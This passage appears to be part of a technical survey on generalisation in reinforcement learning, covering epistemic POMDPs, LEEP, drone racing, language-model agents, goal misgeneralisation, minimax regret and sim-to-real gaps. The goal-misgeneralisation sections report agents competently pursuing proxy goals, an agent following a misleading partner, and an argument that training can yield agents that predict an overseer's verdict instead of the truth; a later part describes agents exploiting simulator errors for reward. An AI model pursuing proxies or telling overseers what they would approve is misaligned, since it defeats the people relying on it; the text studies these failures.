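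With γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats a wrong answer for ever loses 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. An agent that never repeats a guess makes at most nine mistakes and so loses at most (1 − 0.99⁹)/0.01, or about 8.65 points. If both agents' first guesses are right for 90% of new pictures, the first agent loses 10 points per picture on average and the second at most 0.87. Their training scores are identical, so further training on the same pictures would not favour the second.

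Ghosh and colleagues ran this experiment with 10,000 training pictures and a limit of 20 guesses. On new pictures, the standard agent did worse than both an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the types from most to least likely. This problem does not arise in ordinary image classification, because there is only one guess and the most likely answer is always the best one.

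### The epistemic POMDP

The general version of the argument treats the unknown environment as a hidden part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues start from a prior, a probability for each MDP that the real environment might be. The training contexts rule out some of these MDPs and make others more or less likely, which gives a posterior. An epistemic POMDP is then the following task:

1. At the start of each episode, draw one MDP, M, from the posterior.
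2. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends. It observes the state of M as usual, but not which MDP it is in.

In the clothing task, each M is one possible way of labelling all pictures, consistent with the training labels. A policy's return in the epistemic POMDP is its average over the possible environments:

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M from the posterior.

If the real environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in deployment. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best choice for new contexts, given the evidence from the training contexts.

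Unlike a robust planner, the agent here averages over the possible models. Over several steps, it can learn which environment it is in, for example by ruling out a wrong label, so the best policy usually needs memory.

Without a memory, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose an agent gives one label a 90% probability of being correct and another 10%, and future guesses count in full. If it always picked the likelier label, the episode would never end in one case out of ten. The best memoryless policy picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is correct, which gives 75% and 25%. This policy makes 0.6 mistakes on average, while an agent with a memory would make only 0.1.

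Ghosh and colleagues use small constructed examples to show how badly other policies can do:

- A policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a terrible choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 in the rest, while waiting earns nothing. Always taking the action loses about 1 point per step on average, and choosing at random between acting and waiting loses half as much.
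- The best action may be optimal in none of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. One action earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, and another does the reverse. For an agent without a memory, the best policy is to wait, although waiting is never the best action in either environment.
- Adding randomness everywhere is not a general remedy. Suppose the goal lies at the end of either ten left turns or ten right turns. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random on the first turn and then keeps to it, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later junction, it would succeed on only 19%.

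The CoinRun result shows that random actions can make a policy less dependent on details of the training levels, but the last example shows that the best amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each state. A fixed amount is too much in states where the agent knows what to do and may be too little in others.

### LEEP

Nobody can compute a posterior over all possible video games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a small group of policies. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), works as follows:

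1. Draw several sets of levels at random from the training levels, with replacement. Each set leaves out some levels and repeats others, and stands for one environment that the agent might be in.
2. Train a separate policy on each set.
3. Combine the policies. For each action, take the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.
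5. In use, act according to the combined policy.

The third step gives a lot of weight to a policy that disagrees with the others. Suppose three of four policies go left with probability 0.9, and the fourth goes right with probability 0.8. The highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right. Rescaled to sum to 1, they make the combined policy go left 53% of the time, compared with 73% under simple averaging. The combined policy acts almost deterministically where all four policies agree and tries several actions where they disagree. The penalty in the fourth step keeps the policies from drifting so far apart that no single policy could imitate them all.

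The tests ran LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games that have large generalisation gaps, using 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP earned a higher return than PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. LEEP's generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained policy, but LEEP's did not. Training four policies without the penalty helped less, and so did averaging the policies in the third step.

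These results only partly support the theory. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for a posterior. The theory guarantees a good combined policy only if the penalty is large enough, but they chose its size by trying several values on Maze. The combined policy also has no memory, so it can vary its actions after a mistake but cannot rule out actions that have already failed.

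The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is optimal for the agent's beliefs, but if the prior is wrong, it may not be optimal in the real environment. A zookeeper that expects to read 99% of new maps correctly will rely on the map, and if the true figure is 80%, it will do 15 percentage points worse than it would by peeking. The loss is not always large. In the clothing task, a wrong prior changes only the order of the guesses, so working through the labels still incurs a penalty of at most 8.65.

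A more specific weakness of LEEP's approximation is that all its sets consist of training levels, so none can contain something that every training level lacks. Four drone policies that have never encountered a crane may all choose the same wrong way around it, in which case their agreement would be misleading.

### Racing on unseen tracks

In drone racing, where the context is the layout of the gates, a better choice of training contexts can greatly improve performance on unfamiliar tracks. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, compared three approaches on tracks the policies had never flown. Policies trained on a single track completed none of them, and those trained with an earlier method that kept changing the track layout completed 2.4%. Their policy completed 69.8% when it received the drone's state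 and the positions of the next two gates, and 60.8% when it had to find the gates in a camera image.

Two tests suggest that the single-track policies had memorised one flight path. In the first, the researchers added a gate exactly on the path that a policy already flew, so the policy did not need to change its path. The drone passed through the new gate, then lost control and crashed. In the second, a policy trained on a track that begins with a right turn turned right on a track where it should have turned left.

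The new method trains on many tracks at once and replaces a track when the policy stops improving on it, which happened about 3,000 times. It generates each track by drawing a smooth closed curve through random points and placing gates along it. How tracks are generated matters more than the replacement rule. Placing gates at random positions and angles instead halved the policy's score (success rate divided by lap time). Replacing tracks when the policy stopped improving raised the score by about 10% compared with never replacing them, in a test without the penalty on large network weights. Replacing them at random times lowered it slightly.

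Adding memory to the policy lowered the score by 13%. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues, who show that memory helps when the agent is still uncertain about its environment. Here the policy had trained on thousands of tracks and could observe the next two gates directly, so remembering earlier parts of the flight probably added little information.

On four tracks designed by people, the general policy's simulated laps took between 9% and 37% longer than those of policies trained for each track. Training the general policy further on a single track removed this disadvantage, with less than a quarter of the training needed to start from scratch. The general policy also completed all four tracks with a real drone.

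However, a delivery company could not accept a policy that fails on 30% of new routes. Most of the test tracks also came from a generator like the one used in training, and Green and colleagues did not test the policy on very different kinds of track, or with moving gates or new obstacles.

### Language-model agents in new environments

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that shop, search or use software over many steps. A new environment can differ from the training environment in almost every way, including the commands the agent may use. Two studies from 2026 trained small open models in one text environment and tested them in others. These models are far weaker than today's best, so the effect of training on their scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

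Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five environments. Skills carried over well within an environment. After training only on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the larger model's score on hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in one environment had a much smaller and less predictable effect on performance in another. The table gives the scores in WebShop after training in each environment.

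| Training environment | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.30 | 28.59 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 22.97 | 47.07 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 14.46 | 38.30 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.86 | 34.31 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 28.36 | 10.25 |
| WebShop | 87.86 | 86.50 |

Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar test environment. The average gain was a little over 3 points, compared with more than 40 in the training environment. The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment may have come from better search queries. Before training, the model typed the customer's whole request into the shop's search box. Training with a search engine taught it to search for the key details.

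The worst loss came from training on BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the larger model came to depend on this list and could no longer choose valid actions without one. If so, the list resembles the zookeeper's map, since relying on it was a good policy in every training episode. But dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model trained with the same list and its WebShop score nearly doubled.

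Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training a model in one environment usually lowered its scores in others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from two starting points in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or a simulated science laboratory. Scores in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Training in ALFWorld, for example, lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2.

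Different starting points may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and colleagues briefly trained their model in WebShop before the experiment because it could do almost nothing there at first. The later training may have erased this recently learned skill. However, the model had no such preparation in ALFWorld, and its score there still fell from 25.8 to 10.8 after further training in WebShop.

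More realistic environments were not better for training. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than the more realistic ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that long descriptions and long plans matter more than realism, though four environments are too few to establish this. They tested the effect of longer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant sentences, such as the colour of a wall, in half of the training episodes, a textual form of domain randomisation. This raised the average score in unfamiliar environments in all six experiments, by 6% to 43%. The WebShop score after ALFWorld training rose from 15.2 to 23.8, still well below the original 34.4. Letting the model reason step by step in writing also helped preserve its other skills.

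Showing the model examples from several environments before reinforcement learning had mixed effects. With these examples, training in Sokoban lowered the WebShop score by 11% instead of 56%. But the examples did not include Sokoban, and the model's Sokoban score fell by 36% after training in WebShop. Without the examples, that score rose slightly.

Training a model in several environments in turn works well for those environments, but the model can still get worse in environments it wasn't trained in. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it did slightly better in TextCraft than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. When WebShop was left out, training in TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but training in BabyAI afterwards lowered it to 23.0, below the score before any training.

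## Pursuing the wrong goal competently

A drone in an unfamiliar district may keep all its flying skill and still deliver to the wrong place. Suppose that in every simulated district the customer's address has a yellow landing pad and no other address does. A policy that flies to the address and a policy that flies to the yellow pad take the same actions on every training flight and earn the same return. The reward is correct, because the drone receives it only for deliveries to the right address, but it cannot be used to distinguish the two policies. In a real district where only the neighbour has a yellow pad, the policy that flies to the pad still avoids every wall but delivers the parcel to the neighbour.

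Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the underlying problem as a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the environment is ambiguous and training may produce any agent that is optimal in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma shows only that this can happen; how often it does depends on the policies the training algorithm tends to find.

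### Coins, cheese and shields

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Cobbe and colleagues had nearly closed the ordinary generalisation gap in this game with 16,000 levels. Training on six times as many did not prevent this failure, because the coin was at the end of every level. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often.

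A maze experiment had the same outcome. The agent, a mouse, trained with cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and was then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training made that choice wrong, so it is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

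*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that itself brings about the unfamiliar situation. It moves on a grid of 14 by 14 squares with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield are destroyed. Some agents were trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

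An agent with a wrong goal can do more harm if it is competent. Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong spheres, the agent followed it skilfully and scored far worse than a random policy, although its observations included the penalties. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a better model of the world can increase the harm, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

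### Regret and rare levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse what happens when situations that separate the two goals do occur in training, but rarely. They call each situation a level, θ. If V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level under the true goal, the policy's regret is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

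the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy for that level.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy has regret above C on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels.

Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up α = 1% of levels in training and β = 95% in use, and following the proxy gives a regret of at least 0.8 in each distinguishing level. A policy that always follows the proxy has no regret in 99% of training levels and a regret of at most 1 in the rest, so its average regret in training is at most 0.01. In use, its average regret is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

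The general theorem concerns training that gets within ε of the highest average return. If α is at most ε, some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy in use but loses more than βC. In the example, exact optimisation would rule that policy out, but no practical algorithm optimises exactly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider a different objective, minimax regret:

min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ).

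They assume the agent observes which level it is in. It could then act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret in use is also at most ε, whatever β is. With ε = 0.01, the proxy-following policy does not meet this standard because its regret is at least 0.8 in some levels. If the agent can't observe everything about the level, the bound on regret increases by the smallest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve.

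The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary training, since coming within 0.01 of the optimum in every level is much harder than doing so on average. But minimising worst-case regret gives protection that maximising worst-case return, as a robust planner does, would not. A single maze with unreachable cheese would give every policy a worst-case return of zero, as in Abate and colleagues' example. That maze would not affect worst-case regret, because no policy has any regret there.

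### Searching for high-regret levels

Regret-based environment design is meant to approximate this objective. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret and trains the agent on them more often. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary gives the mouse more of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. Prioritised level replay samples levels at random and stores those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both methods need the best possible return in each level. This is usually unknown, so the standard estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

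In the first of three tasks, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and most training levels had few keys and many chests, while the test levels had the reverse. Distinguishing levels made up zero to 10% of the training levels in some runs and 100% in others.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, a form of domain randomisation, produced proxy-seeking agents in the corner and key tasks until the share reached about 10%. In the dish task, a share of 1% was enough to prevent proxy-seeking. At 1% in the corner task, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share, down to one level in 100,000.

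The results were worse with estimated regret. The methods failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, partly because the adversary has to find such a level before it can repeat it. In the key task, ACCEL with the standard estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom earns a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the highest return achieved was a poor guide to the highest return possible. Estimated regret was therefore low in the levels that the agent needed. This is a serious limitation for the drone company, which can't compute exactly the best possible flight through a real district.

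The approach also assumes that the simulator can generate distinguishing levels, although nobody needs to know the proxy in advance. When the training distribution contained none of these levels, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The approach would fail with a drone simulator that always puts the yellow pad at the customer's address.

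The reward must also be right in those levels. If the simulator counted a landing on any yellow pad as a delivery, the pad-seeking drone would have no regret for the adversary to find. Friedl and colleagues describe a case where correct rewards may be unobtainable, in which an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Judging whether code is correct and predicting whether the engineer would call it correct give different answers only when the engineer misses a bug, and in those cases the engineer's label is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict, even if every training label was right. If the labels contain mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will predict the verdict instead of the truth.

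### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Langosco and colleagues suspected that agents learn proxies because they are simpler than the intended goal or bring more frequent rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turn the first idea into a prediction. They measure a policy's complexity, λ, by roughly how precisely the network's parameters must be set to produce it. Their theory describes an idealised learner that updates a probability distribution over policies. After n episodes, it favours a simpler policy 1 over a better policy 2 as long as

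λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) × (G₁ − G₂),

where G is the average regret in training.

They tested this in an open grid without inner walls, with the cheese in the top left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random place in the others. The agent typically learned in three stages. At first it moved up or left at random, then it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. An agent whose training stopped at the second stage would therefore seek the corner rather than the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

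The formula may also explain why rare distinguishing levels are so harmful. With a complexity gap of 200, about the measured gap between the last two stages, and a regret gap of 0.01, the idealised learner would switch to the better policy after about 250,000 episodes. If distinguishing levels were ten times rarer, the regret gap would be 0.001 and the switch would take about 3 million episodes. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner.

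Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, in either one stage or two stages with different targets. Each agent then chose between objects, mostly unfamiliar, in 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of pairs left out of the fit.

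Their model gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get the value of an object. Each stage of training raises the values of the target's features until the total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version where all features learn equally fast and the level is 4:

1. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2.
2. Further training on a red ring starts from a total of 2, since red already has a value. The missing 2 points are split equally, giving red 3 and ring 1.
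3. The cross keeps its value of 2, so the agent prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest target was a ring.

The real agents showed all three effects: old values persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and these stronger features hindered the learning of new ones. The full model lets features learn at different speeds and affect one another. With 57 parameters fitted across all 298 agents, it predicted choices better than the simpler alternatives, and a version fitted only to one-stage training also worked for two-stage training. But a variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

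Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the gem and the line. A preference found with one set of objects may therefore not carry over to another. Brown and Young used only one network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training history.

### Whether the agent has a goal

Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour alone. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the agent does well at the corresponding task there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been running right or running to the wall at the end of the level.

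Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that predicted reward had learned to assign high value to the wall, so the phrase "the agent's goal" describes such a system only loosely.

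There is some evidence that a network can represent a goal internally. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies eleven channels, about halfway through a maze agent's network, that track the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's behaviour. Using activity from a maze where the cheese was in the same place sometimes changed it too, so the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position.

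*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes another test, which psychologists use. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze, a rat that soon stops going to the old place was pursuing a goal, while one that keeps going there was following a habit. The agent that followed its misleading partner despite the penalties looks habitual by this test, unless its goal was to follow the partner, in which case nothing had changed. The result therefore depends on which goal the experimenter has in mind.

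*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural tests depend on how the researcher defines a goal and tests of internal activity depend on how the researcher interprets that activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead combines both kinds of test, because behaviour alone can mislead. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or behave well only because that serves some other goal.

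The drone company does not need to settle this dispute. "It flies to yellow pads" is a useful description if it correctly predicts where the drone will land in new districts, whatever the network contains. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how far past behaviour can determine what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

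## How simulators differ from the world

Even if the delivery drone has learned the right goal and will fly in districts like the ones it trained in, it learned to fly in a simulator whose air, motors and cameras only approximate the real ones.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

The survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separates the reality gap from the difference it makes to a policy. The reality gap has two main parts:

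G_dyn = E[ D( P_sim(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) ) ], with s and a from the real environment,

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) ], with s from the real environment.

D is any measure of how much two distributions differ, such as the L1 distance, and O(· | s) is the distribution of observations in state s. The first part concerns what happens next, and the second what the sensors register. The performance gap, by contrast, belongs to a particular policy:

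G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |,

where J is the policy's expected return.

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. The simulation lemma gives only an upper bound on the harm from model errors, and a policy may never reach the situations the model gets wrong. For example, the simulator's wrong crash rate for the alley creates a small performance gap for a policy that flies through it and none for a policy that takes the detour. Errors can also cancel, as when the simulated motors are too strong but the simulated parcel is heavy enough to offset the extra thrust, so the drone accelerates correctly until it drops the parcel. Conversely, Doyle's example showed that a tiny error in a motor's strength can make an optimal controller unstable.

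Aljalbout and colleagues therefore argue that simulators can't replicate the real world exactly and don't need to. They state the aim of transfer as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap, but this can't be quite right, because a drone that never leaves the ground earns zero in both environments and so has no gap. The company wants a high return in reality, and it can use the performance gap to judge how far to trust the simulated return.

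### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real surfaces deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two objects may stick, slip or separate. To run fast, simulators model contact at single points, simplify the laws of friction, and check for collisions only at intervals, using simplified shapes. So a gripper that holds a parcel firmly in simulation may drop it in reality. Most simulators also treat bodies as perfectly rigid, whereas real frames bend and vibrate.

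A simulator can use the right equations and still be inaccurate if the values in them are wrong. Mass, friction and air resistance are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear and warm up. If a delivery drone's real parcel is heavier than the simulated one, the drone will brake too late and overshoot the landing pad.

A computer also has to advance the equations in small time steps, which introduces errors. Euler's method, the simplest, holds speed and acceleration constant during each step. If a parcel hanging from a cable makes small, frictionless swings once a second, this method multiplies the energy of the swing by 1 + (2πΔt)² at every step of length Δt seconds. With 100 steps per second, the simulated parcel gains about 48% in energy every second although nothing pushes it. With 1,000 steps per second, it gains about 4%, but the simulation takes ten times the computation. Better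 methods have much smaller errors, but these can still accumulate over a long task, so a policy that looked steady in a short test may drift in a longer one.

Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that comes from recording an image line by line. Many simulators also add an independent random error to each sensor reading, while real errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. If position readings are off by 50 centimetres on average and their errors are independent, a policy can average 25 readings to reduce the error to about 10 centimetres. But if satellite signals bounce off a tower and shift all 25 readings by 50 centimetres in the same direction, the average is still off by 50 centimetres, and a policy that relies on it may hit the tower.

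Motors rarely do exactly what the policy commands. Simulators usually model them as responding smoothly and in proportion to commands, but real motors have dead zones and limits on how fast their output can change. Between the policy and the motor there are also controllers and filters that the manufacturer may not disclose, and these can make a sharp manoeuvre jerky or late. A motor's torque also depends on the battery's voltage, which falls under heavy load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include this. If a drone has learned to pull up hard at the last moment, an old battery may not supply enough thrust.

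When there is a delay, even a well-chosen action responds to an earlier situation. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. Many simulators pause the world while the policy computes its next action. Real radio links also lose messages, and a drone that receives none for a long time may brake to a halt, a behaviour that was absent from its policy's training.

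A simulator may count an outcome as a success when nobody could confirm it in reality. It records every position and collision exactly, and designers often use this data to compute rewards or end an episode. A real drone has to detect from its camera images whether the parcel is on the pad, so its score can differ from the simulated one even if it makes the same movements. Designers can also start each simulated episode with objects in any position and moving at any speed, so training may begin from situations that would never arise in use.

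### How optimisation makes the errors worse

Training selects for high simulated reward, whether it comes from real skill or from errors in the simulator. It therefore favours policies whose scores the errors raise, whereas some errors would raise and others would lower the score of a policy chosen independently of them.

*IndustReal* (2023), a study of robotic assembly, explains that in fast simulations of parts in close contact, the parts inevitably sink into one another a little, which real parts can't do. An agent can exploit this to earn reward for an insertion that would fail in reality. The study's remedy is to measure how deeply the parts overlapped in each episode, discard the return if the overlap exceeded 1 millimetre, and otherwise weight the return according to the depth. In a peg-insertion task, agents trained with this combination avoided overlap and learned the task better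 than agents trained with the other options tested.

Selection inflates the score even if no individual simulator contains an error of this kind. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this effect, the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a policy with parameters θ and a simulator with physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Let J(θ, ξ) be the policy's expected return in that simulator. The quantity of interest is the average over all simulators, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], but training can use only n of them:

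Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

For a policy chosen in advance, Ĵₙ(θ) is right on average. For the policy that scores highest on the sample, it is not:

1. Let θ* be the policy with the highest J. In every sample, the highest score is at least the score of θ*, so max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*).
2. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)].
3. The right-hand side is J(θ*), which is max J(θ).

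The average of the maxima is therefore at least the maximum of the averages, and the bias is the difference:

b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0.

It is zero only if θ* is among the best policies in practically every sample.

Suppose a drone can pass a tower on the left or the right. In a west wind, the left route returns 80 and the right route 60. In an east wind, the returns are reversed. The two winds are equally likely and the drone can't tell them apart, so either route returns 70 on average. If the company simulates one wind, it picks the better route for that wind and expects 80. If it simulates two, it expects 80 when they match and 70 when they differ, which averages 75. With ten it expects about 72.5 on average, and with a hundred about 70.8. Each simulator is perfectly accurate, so the excess over 70 comes entirely from choosing the route that did best in the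 sampled winds. The generalisation gap between training and new contexts arises in the same way.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a stranger example. Someone is about to be shot straight up by a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which. The only choice is how far to extend the spring, and the aim is to fly as low as possible. The height is

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg),

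where θ is the chosen extension, m the person's mass, and the stiffness k, the starting extension x and the gravity g depend on the planet. If the sample contains only Mars, the best choice is θ = x for Mars, and the predicted height is zero. On Venus, that same choice sends the person flying. With a mixed sample, the best θ is a weighted average of the two values of x, and it leans towards whichever planet happens to be overrepresented. With 30 samples, the predicted height was still about 0.91 metres lower on average than the best choice could really achieve.

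### A stopping rule based on the bias

Nobody can compute the bias directly, since that would require the best policy over all simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much a trained policy, the candidate, falls short of the best. Its true shortfall is

G = max J(θ) − J(candidate),

which they call the optimality gap. The estimate from n fresh simulators is

Ĝₙ = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(candidate).

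On average, Ĝₙ equals G + b. Neither G nor b can be negative, so if the average estimate is small, both must be small. The candidate must be tested on new simulators because its score is inflated on those it trained with.

Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), uses this as a rule for when to stop training:

1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train a candidate on them.
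2. Draw several new sets. On each, train a reference policy that starts from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the reference in each of the reference's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, try the other references in that simulator. If none does better, count the difference as zero.
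5. Resample the recorded differences many times to get an upper confidence bound on their average.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

If further training on new simulators barely improves the candidate's performance on them, the candidate has probably not overfitted to the old ones. The rule requires a great deal of computation, most of it for reference policies that the company will never use. It also needs good references, because a training algorithm that gets stuck will produce references no better than the candidate, and the estimated gap will be too small.

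The researchers tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines. One uses two motors to tilt a plate and keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole, without any training on the real machines. Policies trained only on the nominal model, which uses the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. The policies trained on random simulators succeeded in most cases.

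These tests support training on many simulators more than they support the stopping rule, because policies from EPOpt, an older method without the rule, also transferred. EPOpt trains on random simulators too, but concentrates on those where the policy performs worst.

The pole experiment also exposed a limit of the whole approach. Every policy did worse on the real cart than expected, and Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear that none of their simulators modelled. The difference between a trained policy's simulated and real scores has two parts:

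Ĵₙ(θ) − J_real(θ) = [ Ĵₙ(θ) − J(θ) ] + [ J(θ) − J_real(θ) ].

The first part comes from overfitting to the sampled simulators and will shrink as more are added, but the second comes from errors that the simulators share, so adding more won't reduce it. SPOTA estimates only the first part. If all the company's simulators leave out the swirling air in the alley, a candidate may pass the test with an estimated gap of zero and still crash. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the real machine lies within the range of the simulators, which nobody can promise.

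### Measured gaps

The policy that scores highest in simulation may not perform best in the real world. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that weighs 31 tonnes fully loaded. Each wheel is on a hydraulic arm that can lift it or press it down. The policy controls the throttle, steering and all six arms, and has to drive the vehicle to a target 25 metres away. The researchers had carefully fitted the simulator to the real vehicle, adjusting about 50 parameters by hand.

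The team tested four policies on a real vehicle. Policy A had trained under ideal conditions. Policy B had trained with a penalty for sudden changes in its commands. Policies C₁ and C₂ had trained with the same penalty, plus sensor noise and delays. Policy A performed best in simulation, but its reward dropped sharply on the real vehicle. It had learned to switch its throttle and steering commands rapidly between extremes, which is called bang-bang control. This produced smooth motion in simulation, but on the real vehicle the team could hear the hydraulic motors struggling to build up and release pressure.

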